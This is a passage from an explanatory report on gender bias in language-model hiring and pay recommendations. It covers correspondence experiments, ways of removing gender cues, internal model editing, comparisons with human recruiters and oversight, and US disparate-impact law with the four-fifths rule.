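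The same split by occupation appears in Mexico. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested one model with more than 14,000 invented CVs in six occupations, changing only the candidate's name and stated gender. The same CV scored higher as a man's when the job was truck driving, and higher as a woman's when it was nursing or primary teaching.

| Experiment | What the model saw | What it gave | Who came out ahead |
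|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One real résumé | A score | Women, in at least one industry for most models |
| An, Huang, Lin and Tai | One invented résumé | A score | Women, but Black men behind |
| Rozado | Two CVs and a job description | A choice | Women |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | A job advertisement and two equally qualified candidates | A choice | Men in most models, women in female-dominated jobs |
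| Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa | One invented CV | A score | The gender that usually does the job |
| *Automating inequality?* | One résumé written by a model | A score | The gender that usually does the job |

### Why the results differ

The mix of occupations can't fully explain why the studies disagree, though Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted each other because opposite effects cancelled out. If every model penalised whichever gender is in the minority, women would have been at a disadvantage in the construction résumés that Wang and colleagues used. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured women there too.

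The distinction between level and ordering, which sorted out the story experiments, helps here as well. Suppose the gap in occupation $o$ follows a straight line:

$$\Delta_o=\lambda+\beta\,(s_o-50)$$

Here $s_o$ is the official female share in per cent, $\lambda$ is the model's general lean towards women, and $\beta$ is how much the gap changes with each point of that share. The PNAS figures suggest a $\beta$ of roughly 0.06 and a $\lambda$ near zero. A second model with the same $\beta$ but a $\lambda$ of 4 would score women 1.3% higher than men in an occupation that is 5% female and 6.4% higher in one that is 90% female. An experiment on this model would find a preference for women in every occupation, even though the model links jobs with gender just as strongly as the first. A model with a negative $\lambda$ would favour men in most jobs and women only in the most female ones, much like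 the models that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested.

So the experiments' results may differ mainly in the general lean, while the slope is more consistent. It appeared in three of the six, which used different models and covered three countries' labour markets. A team that publishes only an overall average can't confirm or rule it out.

A model that scores full résumés can compare applicants' qualifications. In the Indian experiment, the candidates were assumed to be equally qualified, so the model had only the advertisement and the candidates' gender to base its choice on. This is closer to an occupation template than to résumé screening, much like the nursing question in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*. Because the prompt contained so little other evidence, the result is a poor guide to how large the effect would be with real applications.

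The wording of a job advertisement can itself be gendered. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reviews research by Sivakaminathan and Musi, which found that advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this framing when it evaluated candidates. Two experiments on the same occupation could therefore produce different results because one used real advertisements and the other used only a job title.

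Experiments that hold the résumé constant measure only how a model judges applicants. If the model also writes the résumés, it can put women at a disadvantage before it scores them. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, nearly 17,300 for each gender, and then score them from 1 to 100. *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* (Science News) reports that the résumés for women described younger and less experienced people and got lower scores. According to Stanford University (2025), older men received higher ratings even when the initial information was the same.

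A lower score for a less experienced applicant is not in itself unfair, since a perfectly impartial judge would give one too. The bias in this experiment comes at least partly from the writing of the résumés, because ChatGPT gave invented women fewer years of experience than invented men. The same model could still score Maria above David when their résumés are identical. These results are therefore compatible with those of An, Huang, Lin and Tai, which measure a different stage.

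A model can give two applicants the same score, but if it has to pick one and nothing else separates them, even a slight preference for women's names may lead it to choose the woman nearly every time. The share of choices that go to women therefore exaggerates the size of the preference. An employer who compares applicants side by side would see a gap close to the one in choices. An employer who interviews everyone above a fixed score would see the smaller gap in scores, except near the cut-off, where a slight difference can decide who gets an interview.

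**The order of the candidates.** Models that compare two CVs are also influenced by which one comes first. In Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, the preprint of the 22-model experiment, each pair of CVs appears twice with the names swapped. If CV A stays in first place, the two rounds look like this:

| Round | First CV | Second CV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, under the name David | B, under the name Maria |
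| 2 | A, under the name Maria | B, under the name David |

Maria is listed first once and gets each CV once, so neither the order nor a difference in CV quality can produce an overall preference for her. A model that always chose the first candidate would pick David in round 1 and Maria in round 2, and so would favour neither overall.

A habit of choosing the first candidate can hide a gender preference, though. Suppose a model automatically takes the first candidate in 40% of cases and chooses the woman in 60% of the others. If the experiment swaps the names so that women come first half the time, women get 56% of the choices overall, which understates the preference in the cases where the model compared the candidates. An experiment that always listed the woman second would be more misleading, because the habit would look like bias against women.

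Swapping the order of the candidates keeps the order effect from skewing the experiment's results, but an employer normally sends each list to the model once, in a single order, and whoever is at the top may benefit. In a January report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) takes the order effect as a sign that models' selections can be very sensitive to the structure of the prompt. The effect is also a reason to doubt that the choices reflect a careful comparison of the candidates.

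Some screening systems rank résumés by their similarity to the job description, without judging whether anyone should get the job. They turn each résumé and the job description into vectors, lists of numbers like those in the early research on word associations, and measure how close each résumé's vector is to the job's. Brookings describes a simulation of this kind in which some systems discriminated significantly by gender and race, with Black men the worst affected. Results from conversational models that favour women are weak evidence of how these systems behave.

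The models in these experiments range from GPT-3.5 to GPT 5.4, and the Bocconi project shows how much a conclusion can change over time. In a seminar abstract of December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminate against women, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, and that the bias grows when models both write and screen the applications. *CV Germain Gauthier* later listed the paper, then under review, as *Artificial Inequality: Large Language Models Disadvantage Women Job Seekers*. The published version, whose title has a question mark, reports an average gap near zero.

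Newer models are an obvious explanation, since GPT 5.4 and the others didn't exist in 2024, but the researchers may also have changed the occupations, prompts or analysis since then. Isolating the effect of the model requires running the same applications through old and new models, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* does with 13 models ordered by release date.

Gaebler and colleagues suggest that so many models lean towards women because developers try to correct bias in post-training. This fits the evidence from the two OLMo models, whose stories included more women after post-training. It might also explain why the lean varies so much between models, since each developer trains its models differently. But it is a hypothesis, as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge. Testing it properly would mean running the same correspondence experiment on a model at each stage of its training. This would be harder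 than asking for stories, because a base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to score a résumé.

### Recommended pay

Unlike the gaps in scores, the gaps in salary recommendations don't cancel out. In the PNAS experiment, models that knew the applicant's gender recommended on average 1.6% less for women than for men with comparable details. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79 a month, or $950 a year. In occupations with an especially wide pay gap between women and men, the difference could reach about $186 a month. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far smaller than the pay gap in the actual workforce.

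Results were less uniform when a name indicated the applicant's gender than when the gender was stated. In occupations with a wide pay gap, five of the six models recommended lower pay for applicants with women's names, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them. An auditor who tested only GPT 5.4, and only with names, would have missed the bias in the other five models.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), all four models recommended higher salary targets for applicants with men's names across 80,000 queries. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 54% of the time at the lower end of that range and 65% at the upper end, compared with 50% if there were no bias. In a smaller experiment of 6,000 queries that stated the applicant's gender,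 men also got higher recommendations for every combination of occupation and age.

The models also recommended wider negotiating ranges to men, by $2,961 on average and by up to $6,892 in one model. A wider range gives an applicant more room to ask for a high figure within the recommendation, so it could affect the outcome even if the midpoint were the same for everyone.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them. Some models recommended about 89 cents for women for every dollar they recommended for men. The models would therefore have appeared biased against men if the researchers had tested only hiring, and against women if they had tested only salaries.

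"Should this person get the job?" looks like a test of fairness, and post-training may have taught models to be careful with it. "What should this person earn?" is closer to a request for a fact about the labour market, where women earn less on average, and a model that predicts typical pay will reproduce that gap. No experiment has yet confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the salary question has the same flaw as a descriptive benchmark, because women's lower current pay in an occupation does not justify paying the next woman less.

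Applicants who ask a model what salary to request are unlikely to notice gender bias in its answer. Antipov reports the Bocconi researchers' concern that a woman may take the suggested figure as an objective valuation of her work and ask for less in the interview, without knowing that the model would have suggested a higher figure to a man.

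## The case against letting such models select candidates, and the replies

The case against letting a language model choose between job applicants draws on both the template tests and the hiring experiments. It has five premises:

1. The model associates jobs with a gender.
2. That association can affect how the model judges an applicant.
3. An applicant's gender has no bearing on how well they would do the job.
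4. A small effect, repeated over many applications, excludes many people.
5. The employer usually can't see it happening.

The conclusion is that employers shouldn't let such models select candidates.

There is strong evidence that models associate jobs with a gender, but weaker evidence that this association affects hiring. Several experiments found that models favour the gender that usually does the job, but none showed that the association itself caused a candidate's lower score. Gender is irrelevant to hiring, with rare exceptions such as casting an actress.

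Even a small bias can affect many applications when a vendor screens millions of them. The vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied had assessed 4 million applications. If half of those came from women, a bias that lowered women's pass rate by one percentage point would cause 20,000 more applications to fail.

An employer can't see whether a candidate's name changed the model's decision, because each real application arrives under only one name. Reading the model's explanations doesn't help much. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had Claude 4 Sonnet screen the same résumés under different names and pronouns. The decision changed for 63 résumés, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from a government career would transfer to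 a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look reasonable to an employer who saw only one of them.

The argument also depends on the employer having a better way to choose. People who defend these models by pointing to the failings of human recruiters are disputing this.

### Is a model that matches the workforce simply accurate?

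If 3.1% of plumbers are women, a model that expects a plumber to be a man will be right 97% of the time. That is a good defence against the charge of bias when the model has to guess a plumber's gender. But an employer wants to know how good an applicant is, and can't learn that from the official share of plumbers who are women.

Suppose a country has 10,000 licensed plumbers, 310 of them (3.1%) women, and that 20% of the 9,690 men are excellent. The table shows three possibilities for how many of the women are excellent. All the figures are invented except the 3.1%.

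| Women who are excellent | Excellent women | Excellent men | Women among all plumbers | Women among excellent plumbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 1,938 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 62 | 1,938 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 93 | 1,938 | 3.1% | 4.6% |

The official share is the same in every row, so an employer can't use it to judge whether a licensed woman is likely to be worse than, as good as or better than a licensed man. The last column shows why the mistake is easy to make. Even if women are one and a half times as likely as men to be excellent, more than 95% of excellent plumbers are men, and text about excellent plumbers will mostly be about men. Instead, an employer considering Maria's application needs to know what share of licensed women are excellent.

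When few women work in a trade, those who do can even be more able, on average, than the men. Suppose that aptitude for plumbing follows the same bell curve in women and men, and that the top half of the men enter the trade but discouragement keeps out all but the top tenth of the women. The average woman in the trade would then be about 1.75 standard deviations above the general mean, and the average man 0.80. If employers trained female apprentices badly, the women could instead be less able on average. Which group is more able depends on how people entered the trade and what happened to them there.

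Making hires match the workforce would discriminate if the gender mix of the applicants differed from that of the workforce. Suppose 1,000 equally able people, 100 of them women, apply for 100 plumbing jobs. An employer who matched women's official share of plumbing jobs would hire about three women and 97 men, so 3% of the women and nearly 11% of the men would get a job.

### Judging a person by the group average

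Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for judging someone partly by the average of their group because information about the person is incomplete. It requires no dislike of the group. Suppose an employer gives applicants a test that measures ability imperfectly. Under standard assumptions, the best estimate of an applicant's ability is

$$\hat q = r\,x + (1-r)\,\mu_g$$

Here $x$ is the test result, $\mu_g$ is the average ability of the applicant's group, and $r$ is the reliability of the test, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose the employer believes that male applicants average 74 and female applicants 70. David and Maria both score 80. With a reliability of 0.5, the employer estimates David's ability at 77 and Maria's at 75. With a reliability of 0.9, the estimates are 79.4 and 79.0.

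Using group averages to estimate candidates' ability makes an employer's estimates more accurate overall if the averages are right. But labour statistics can't supply those averages, because they count workers and don't measure ability. A language model doesn't have a reliable source for them either, since its training text mixes facts about workers with stereotypes. An employer who relies on such a model may therefore be acting on a difference in ability that doesn't exist.

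Judging candidates by group averages is open to a moral objection even when the averages are correct. Maria did as well as David on the test but gets a lower estimate because of how other women performed. The employer could avoid most of this problem with a better test, such as a practical task, because the group average would then be nearly irrelevant. A full work history should help a model in the same way, although it didn't remove the scoring bias in the Bocconi experiment.

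### How biased selection can confirm itself

Biased selection can also change the statistics that seem to justify it. If women make up a share $a$ of equally able applicants, and their chance of being hired is $k$ times that of men, their share of new hires is

$$\frac{a\,k}{a\,k+(1-a)}$$

Suppose that women are 10% of the workers in a trade and 20% of its applicants, and that a tenth of the workers are replaced each year. With equal treatment, women's share of the trade would reach 16.5% after ten years. If female applicants were only 0.6 times as likely as male applicants to be hired, women would be 13% of new hires, and their share of the trade would reach 12%. A model that estimated women's share at 12% would then match the official figure, even though biased selection had lowered that figure.

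The effect could grow if seeing few women in a trade leads fewer women to apply. News reports and biographies would then feature fewer women from that trade, and developers would train later models on that text. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* warns that such feedback loops can operate in hiring without decision-makers knowing.

The evidence covers only parts of this loop. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that an algorithm that recommends candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recommended women less often than men. They suggest that it may have learned this from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos, but they didn't test this. A single employer is also too small to change a national figure noticeably, so many employers would have to use systems with similar biases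 to do so.

### Removing names

One reply is to hide the applicant's gender so that the model can't use it. But parts of an application other than the name also suggest gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed this in 2019 with programs that predicted people's occupations from online biographies. The programs still performed differently for women and men after the researchers had deleted names and pronouns.

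*When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (Frermann, Njoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Melbourne analysis of 2,000 CVs. Women used verbs such as "assist" and "learn" more often than men in the same occupation, and machine-learning models could identify gender without names or pronouns. The researchers also had the version of ChatGPT then available rate CVs for six occupations. Changing a man's name to a woman's did not affect the ratings, but a gap for parental leave lowered them in every occupation, for fathers as well as mothers. Women are more likely to have such a gap, so this penalty would affect them more even if the model could not identify anyone's gender.

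Résumés written by language models can contain stronger clues to gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 real job-seeker profiles with 40 names and had several models write a German résumé for each combination. They then deleted the names and contact details and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple program still correctly identified whether the original name was a man's or a woman's for 83% of ChatGPT's résumés and 88% of Gemini's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

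The most consistent clue was the gender-neutral word "Fachkraft" (specialist), which the models used more for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used forms of "Fachmann" and Gemini more often used "Profi". The program needed only five to seven words on average for these two models, so replacing a few words might hide much of the signal. Applicants can also leave out their names when they ask a model to write a résumé.

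Text written by people may reveal less about gender than text written by models. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), models identified the gender of applicants to a medical training programme with 63% accuracy after the researchers had made every name and pronoun female. Deleting the most revealing words lowered the accuracy only to 60%. The documents and methods are too different for a direct comparison with the German résumés, but the lower accuracy is consistent with the Bocconi finding that models write differently for women and men.

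Leininger and colleagues warn that being able to recover gender from a résumé doesn't prove that a hiring system discriminates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions as well, by having 18 models assess résumés without names for 100 jobs in Singapore. The résumés for each job differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed, which the researchers chose to suggest a gender and an ethnicity. For example, building custom PCs suggested a man and baking pastries a woman.

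With all these details present, the models identified the intended gender almost perfectly. When they scored résumés one at a time, the male versions ranked above the female ones in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. When they compared each version with a résumé that had no such details, the male versions did better in only two groups. Ethnicity had a larger effect than gender in both tests.

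The overall order of the groups was similar in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, so the result doesn't seem to come from stereotypes about particular jobs. It probably also overstates the effect of real hobbies, because Tan and colleagues picked stereotyped ones that the models would recognise. Some of these hobbies could be relevant to the work, such as membership of a robotics club, which an employer might reasonably value.

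Removing only some of the gender cues seems to reduce the bias without eliminating it. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models chose between a man and a woman for benefits such as promotions, loans and university places. They chose the woman 56.4% of the time when a label stated each person's gender, and 54.1% when only the names remained.

Removing more information from résumés can make screening less effective. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, deleted gender-predicting words from 709,000 résumés. This hid much of the information about gender, but after a certain point the screening program performed worse, presumably because some of the deleted words described relevant skills or experience.

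Hiding gender from everyone also makes bias harder to detect. In 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers later had to infer gender from first names to check whether women and men were treated equally. An employer can avoid this problem by recording gender separately and keeping it out of the model's input.

### Editing gender inside the model

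A developer can try to remove gender's influence inside the model instead of removing gender from the application. Karvonen and Marks tested this on four open models. They took 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and had the models decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

With simple prompts, the gender gaps in the open models' interview rates were at most 2.3 percentage points. The gaps grew when the researchers added a description of Meta's company culture, reaching 11.3 points for one combination of model and instruction. Nearly all the gaps favoured women. An employer who had tested only the simple prompt would have underestimated how large the gaps could become.

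The researchers then looked for a direction in the models' internal numbers that separates men from women, much as An and colleagues did. They found it by comparing the average internal numbers for the two genders in a separate set of artificial examples. While the model read a résumé, they moved its internal state to the midpoint between the male and female averages along that direction:

$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

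Here $v$ is the list of internal numbers, $u$ is the gender direction (with length 1) and $b$ is the midpoint between the male and female averages. If the male average is 2 and the female average is 6, every résumé gets the value 4 along this direction, and the rest of the model's internal state stays the same. They did the same for race, and repeated the edit at every layer and every token.

The table shows the results with the Meta description. The gaps are women's interview rate minus men's, in percentage points. The averages cover the four anti-bias instructions.

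| Model | Average gap before | Average gap after | Largest gap after, any instruction | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 53.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 79.6% | 79.3% |

The edit clearly helped Mistral, whose average gap fell by about two thirds. It helped Gemma-3 12B less than the average suggests, because that model still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, and these gaps partly cancel out in the average. With only 111 résumés, some of the remaining gaps may be due to chance, but an employer would use one instruction, not the average of four.

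The edit also changed how many people Gemma-3 12B would interview. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must have affected something else in the model's judgement. With one of the instructions, the model accepted 48% of men and 51% of women before the edit, and 72% and 73% after it. Removing a preference for women would not have raised both rates so much.

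General ability declined less. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop again in Gemma-3 12B.

This edit is still more promising than telling a model to be neutral, which changed almost nothing in the Bocconi experiment. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which employers don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet. The researchers could not edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, which also showed gender gaps in these tests. The experiment used résumés from only one field, so it can't show whether the edit would remove opposite biases in carpentry and nursing. It also didn't test whether the edit works when hobbies or wording, rather than names and pronouns, suggest gender.

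### Compared with human recruiters

Human recruiters discriminate too, so rejecting a biased model could leave applicants worse off. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, in which résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Kaya and Bogers review research in which recruiters on a real platform contacted people from immigrant and minority backgrounds 4% to 19% less often than other citizens. They also cite evidence that employers disadvantage women in male-dominated fields, especially when the recruiter or owner is older.

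These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2.7% gap in the Bocconi models' scores, because the effect of a score gap on callbacks depends on the employer's cut-off. A fair comparison would give recruiters and the model the same applications for the same jobs, and measure the same decision. It should also check how well each identifies good workers, because choosing at random would treat women and men equally but be useless to the employer.

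A widely used model could do more harm than an equally biased recruiter because it could repeat the same mistake about an applicant at every employer that uses it. Suppose Maria applies for ten jobs and has a 20% chance of an interview for each. If ten recruiters decide independently, she has an 89% chance of getting at least one interview. If all ten employers use the same model and it always gives her the same verdict, her chance is still 20%. The actual difference would be smaller, because recruiters often agree with each other and a model's verdicts vary with the prompt and the job.

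The research at Jobindex comes closest to a real comparison for gender. It covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the algorithm scored how well CVs matched the advertisement and showed recruiters a list of 100 candidates. Recruiters could use the list or skip it and search for themselves, and they couldn't see names, photos or gender in the search results. (The algorithm is a specialised matching system, not a chatbot, and Kaya works for Jobindex.)

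The measure is the proportion of available women whom recruiters contacted divided by the proportion of available men whom they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. For the algorithm alone, the calculation assumes that recruiters would have contacted the candidates at the top of its list.

| Who made the selection | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
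| Recruiters who used the list, all their choices | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters did better than the algorithm, and they did best when they used its list, with a ratio of 0.85 compared with 0.81 without it. However, they chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so this difference may come from the vacancies. The comparison between the algorithm and the recruiters who used its list is stronger because it can be made for the same jobs, where the algorithm's ratio was 0.71.

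The ratio compares everyone in the database, not just people qualified for the job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination. If most vacancies were in engineering and most women in the database were nurses, even a fair recruiter would contact fewer women. But Kaya and Bogers also found that recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85% of job categories. These included some female-dominated ones, such as nursing and childcare, where the models in the Bocconi experiment tended to favour women.

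### Having a person check the ranking

Many employers would keep a person in charge and use the model only for advice. This helps only if the person notices bad advice and is willing to reject it.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two from another racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The experiment tested race and used only male candidates, so it is indirect evidence about gender.

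Without recommendations, participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. This rose to 90% when simulated AI recommendations always favoured white candidates, and fell to 9% when they always favoured the other candidates. When the bias was more moderate, participants' choices closely followed the recommendations. Even people who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it.

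Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. They were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the specific comparisons was statistically significant. The result justifies more research on training reviewers, but it is too weak for employers to rely on such training yet.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants, either alone or with advice from one of two systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants that relying on the second system could lead them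 to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender affected the grade.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, because people could override its advice too. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

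People may also use the same advice differently for women and men. In preliminary results from *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a high AI score helped male candidates more than female ones. If this holds, equal scores from the model would still lead to unequal decisions.

The Jobindex results are more encouraging, perhaps because recruiters there did more than approve a ranking. They could ignore the list, and most of those who used it also searched for other candidates. A recruiter who sees only the top 20 of 200 applicants can't reconsider a woman the model wrongly ranked 40th. Human review is therefore more likely to work if the reviewer also reads some rejected applications, and if at least some reviewers form a judgement before they see the model's. The experiments haven't tested this arrangement directly.

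### Two conclusions of different strength

The five premises could support either a ban on using these models in hiring or a rule against using them without testing them for the particular job. A ban needs much stronger versions of some of the premises.

| Premise | For no use without job-specific testing | For no use in hiring at all |
|---|---|---|
| The model associates jobs with a gender | Helpful as a warning, but not essential | Helpful, but far from sufficient |
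| The association can affect judgements | A realistic possibility is enough | Unacceptable bias must remain in every system, even after correction |
| Gender is irrelevant to merit | Needed | Needed |
| Small effects exclude many people | Needed | Needed, and the harm must be worse than with other ways of selecting |
| The employer can't see the effect | True in ordinary use | Must remain true even with testing |

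The evidence doesn't support the stronger versions of the case against using these models. Correspondence experiments can reveal an effect that an employer would otherwise miss. Some models show little bias in some tasks, and editing a model's internals can reduce it in others. No one has shown that human recruiters generally treat women and men more equally than models do, although they did at Jobindex. Someone might still oppose all use of these models because applicants deserve to have a person judge them, but that objection would apply equally to a model with no gender bias.

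The case for requiring tests is much stronger, because it needs only a realistic risk of serious harm that the employer would not otherwise notice. It also holds whether the bias comes from a stereotype about the job or a general preference for men, because the employer has a problem if changing David to Maria lowers the score.

Even this weaker conclusion is demanding for employers. The gaps Karvonen and Marks measured changed with the company description, so employers have to test a model with their own prompts. Knowledge at Wharton reports that research by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues on 11 models led to a similar recommendation, since a model may behave differently with another task, prompt or group of applicants. A good result for nurses would be weak evidence about carpenters, and an employer who can't test the system for carpenters should not use it to choose them.

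## What employment law and bias audits require

No US federal law requires employers to test hiring models for gender bias, but an employer whose model discriminates can still lose in court. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes two theories of discrimination under Title VII. *Disparate treatment* is intentionally treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex. *Disparate impact* is using a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage, which can be unlawful even if the employer never intended to discriminate.

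A model that scores the same application lower under the name Maria than under David looks more like disparate treatment, because only the applicant's apparent gender has changed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer breaks the law if changing the employee's sex would have led it to a different choice. A correspondence experiment makes the same comparison. But the Court was describing employers who intentionally rely on sex, and an employer who doesn't know that its software responds to names has not obviously done so. Courts have not settled whether the model's use of gender counts as the employer's own. An employer who keeps using a model after seeing test results that show it scores women lower is in a much weaker legal position.

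Disparate impact fits better when the model responds to something other than gender. For example, ChatGPT gave lower ratings to CVs with a gap for parental leave, which applied to fathers too but would affect more women. In court, applicants would first have to show that the practice causes a disparity. The employer would then have to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeded, the applicants could win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

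Title VII also limits how an employer can correct a biased model. It prohibits adjusting the results of employment tests or using different cut-offs on the basis of sex. An employer who found that a model scored women 2.7% too low for carpentry jobs probably couldn't legally add the 2.7% back. Replacing the model, or removing gender cues from everyone's application, would be safer.

### The four-fifths rule

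The usual American measure of disparate impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's *selection rate*, the proportion of its applicants who pass, with that of the group that does best:

$$r_g=\frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

Here $s_g$ is the selection rate of group $g$ and $s_{\max}$ is the highest selection rate of any group. If the *impact ratio* $r_g$ is below 0.8, the guidelines generally treat the result as evidence of adverse impact, hence the name *four-fifths rule*. Because a low ratio could be due to chance, Bommasani and colleagues also require a statistically significant difference:

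$$z=\frac{s_{\max}-s_g}{\text{se}},\qquad \text{se}^2=q\,(1-q)\,\frac{n_{\max}+n_g}{n_{\max}\,n_g}$$

Here se is the standard error of the difference, each $n$ is the number of applicants in one group, and $q$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The difference is significant if $z$ is at least 1.96.

Investigators use the four-fifths rule to identify possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 may have a lawful explanation, and an employer may have no lawful explanation for a ratio of 0.85. The result also depends on how selective the employer is. In the Bocconi researchers' simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen in the most male-dominated occupations. A gap of that size puts the ratio below four fifths only if fewer than 24% of men pass.

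The result also depends on which applicants the auditor groups together. Suppose an employer uses one model to fill two jobs, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70, against women |
| Job B | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70, against men |
| Both jobs pooled | 85 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 1.00 |

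Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each difference is statistically significant ($z$ is about 2.15). The pooled figures are equal because the two disparities cancel out.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose that job C accepts half of its applicants and job D accepts a fifth, and that each job accepts women and men at the same rate. If 160 men and 40 women apply for C, and 40 men and 160 women apply for D, the pooled selection rates are 44% for men and 26% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.59, although it is 1.00 within each job. Women and men tend to apply for different jobs, so a pooled gender audit can easily produce this error.

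### What pooling hid at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues found the first of these problems in real hiring data. They studied pymetrics, a company whose algorithms assessed applicants by how they played a set of online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the playing style of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended. The data cover 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022.

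With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.32%. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, about 40,000 more of these applications would have advanced if the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group.

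Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so these percentages include a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. Missing data on race is a larger weakness. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers could not test positions where fewer than 30 did, so they probably missed some disparities.

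The results for gender were very different. Seventeen positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men, less than 2% of the positions tested. The study is therefore not evidence that gender bias was common at pymetrics. Also, an algorithm that scores games may behave quite differently from a language model that reads résumés.

Equal overall selection rates can hide gender bias within occupations. Bommasani and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an algorithm that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet selects men and women at equal rates overall. Language models can show a milder version of this pattern, as in the PNAS experiment, where opposite gaps produced an average close to zero.

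Auditing each position separately still does not show whether many employers reject the same person, because each impact ratio covers a single job. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

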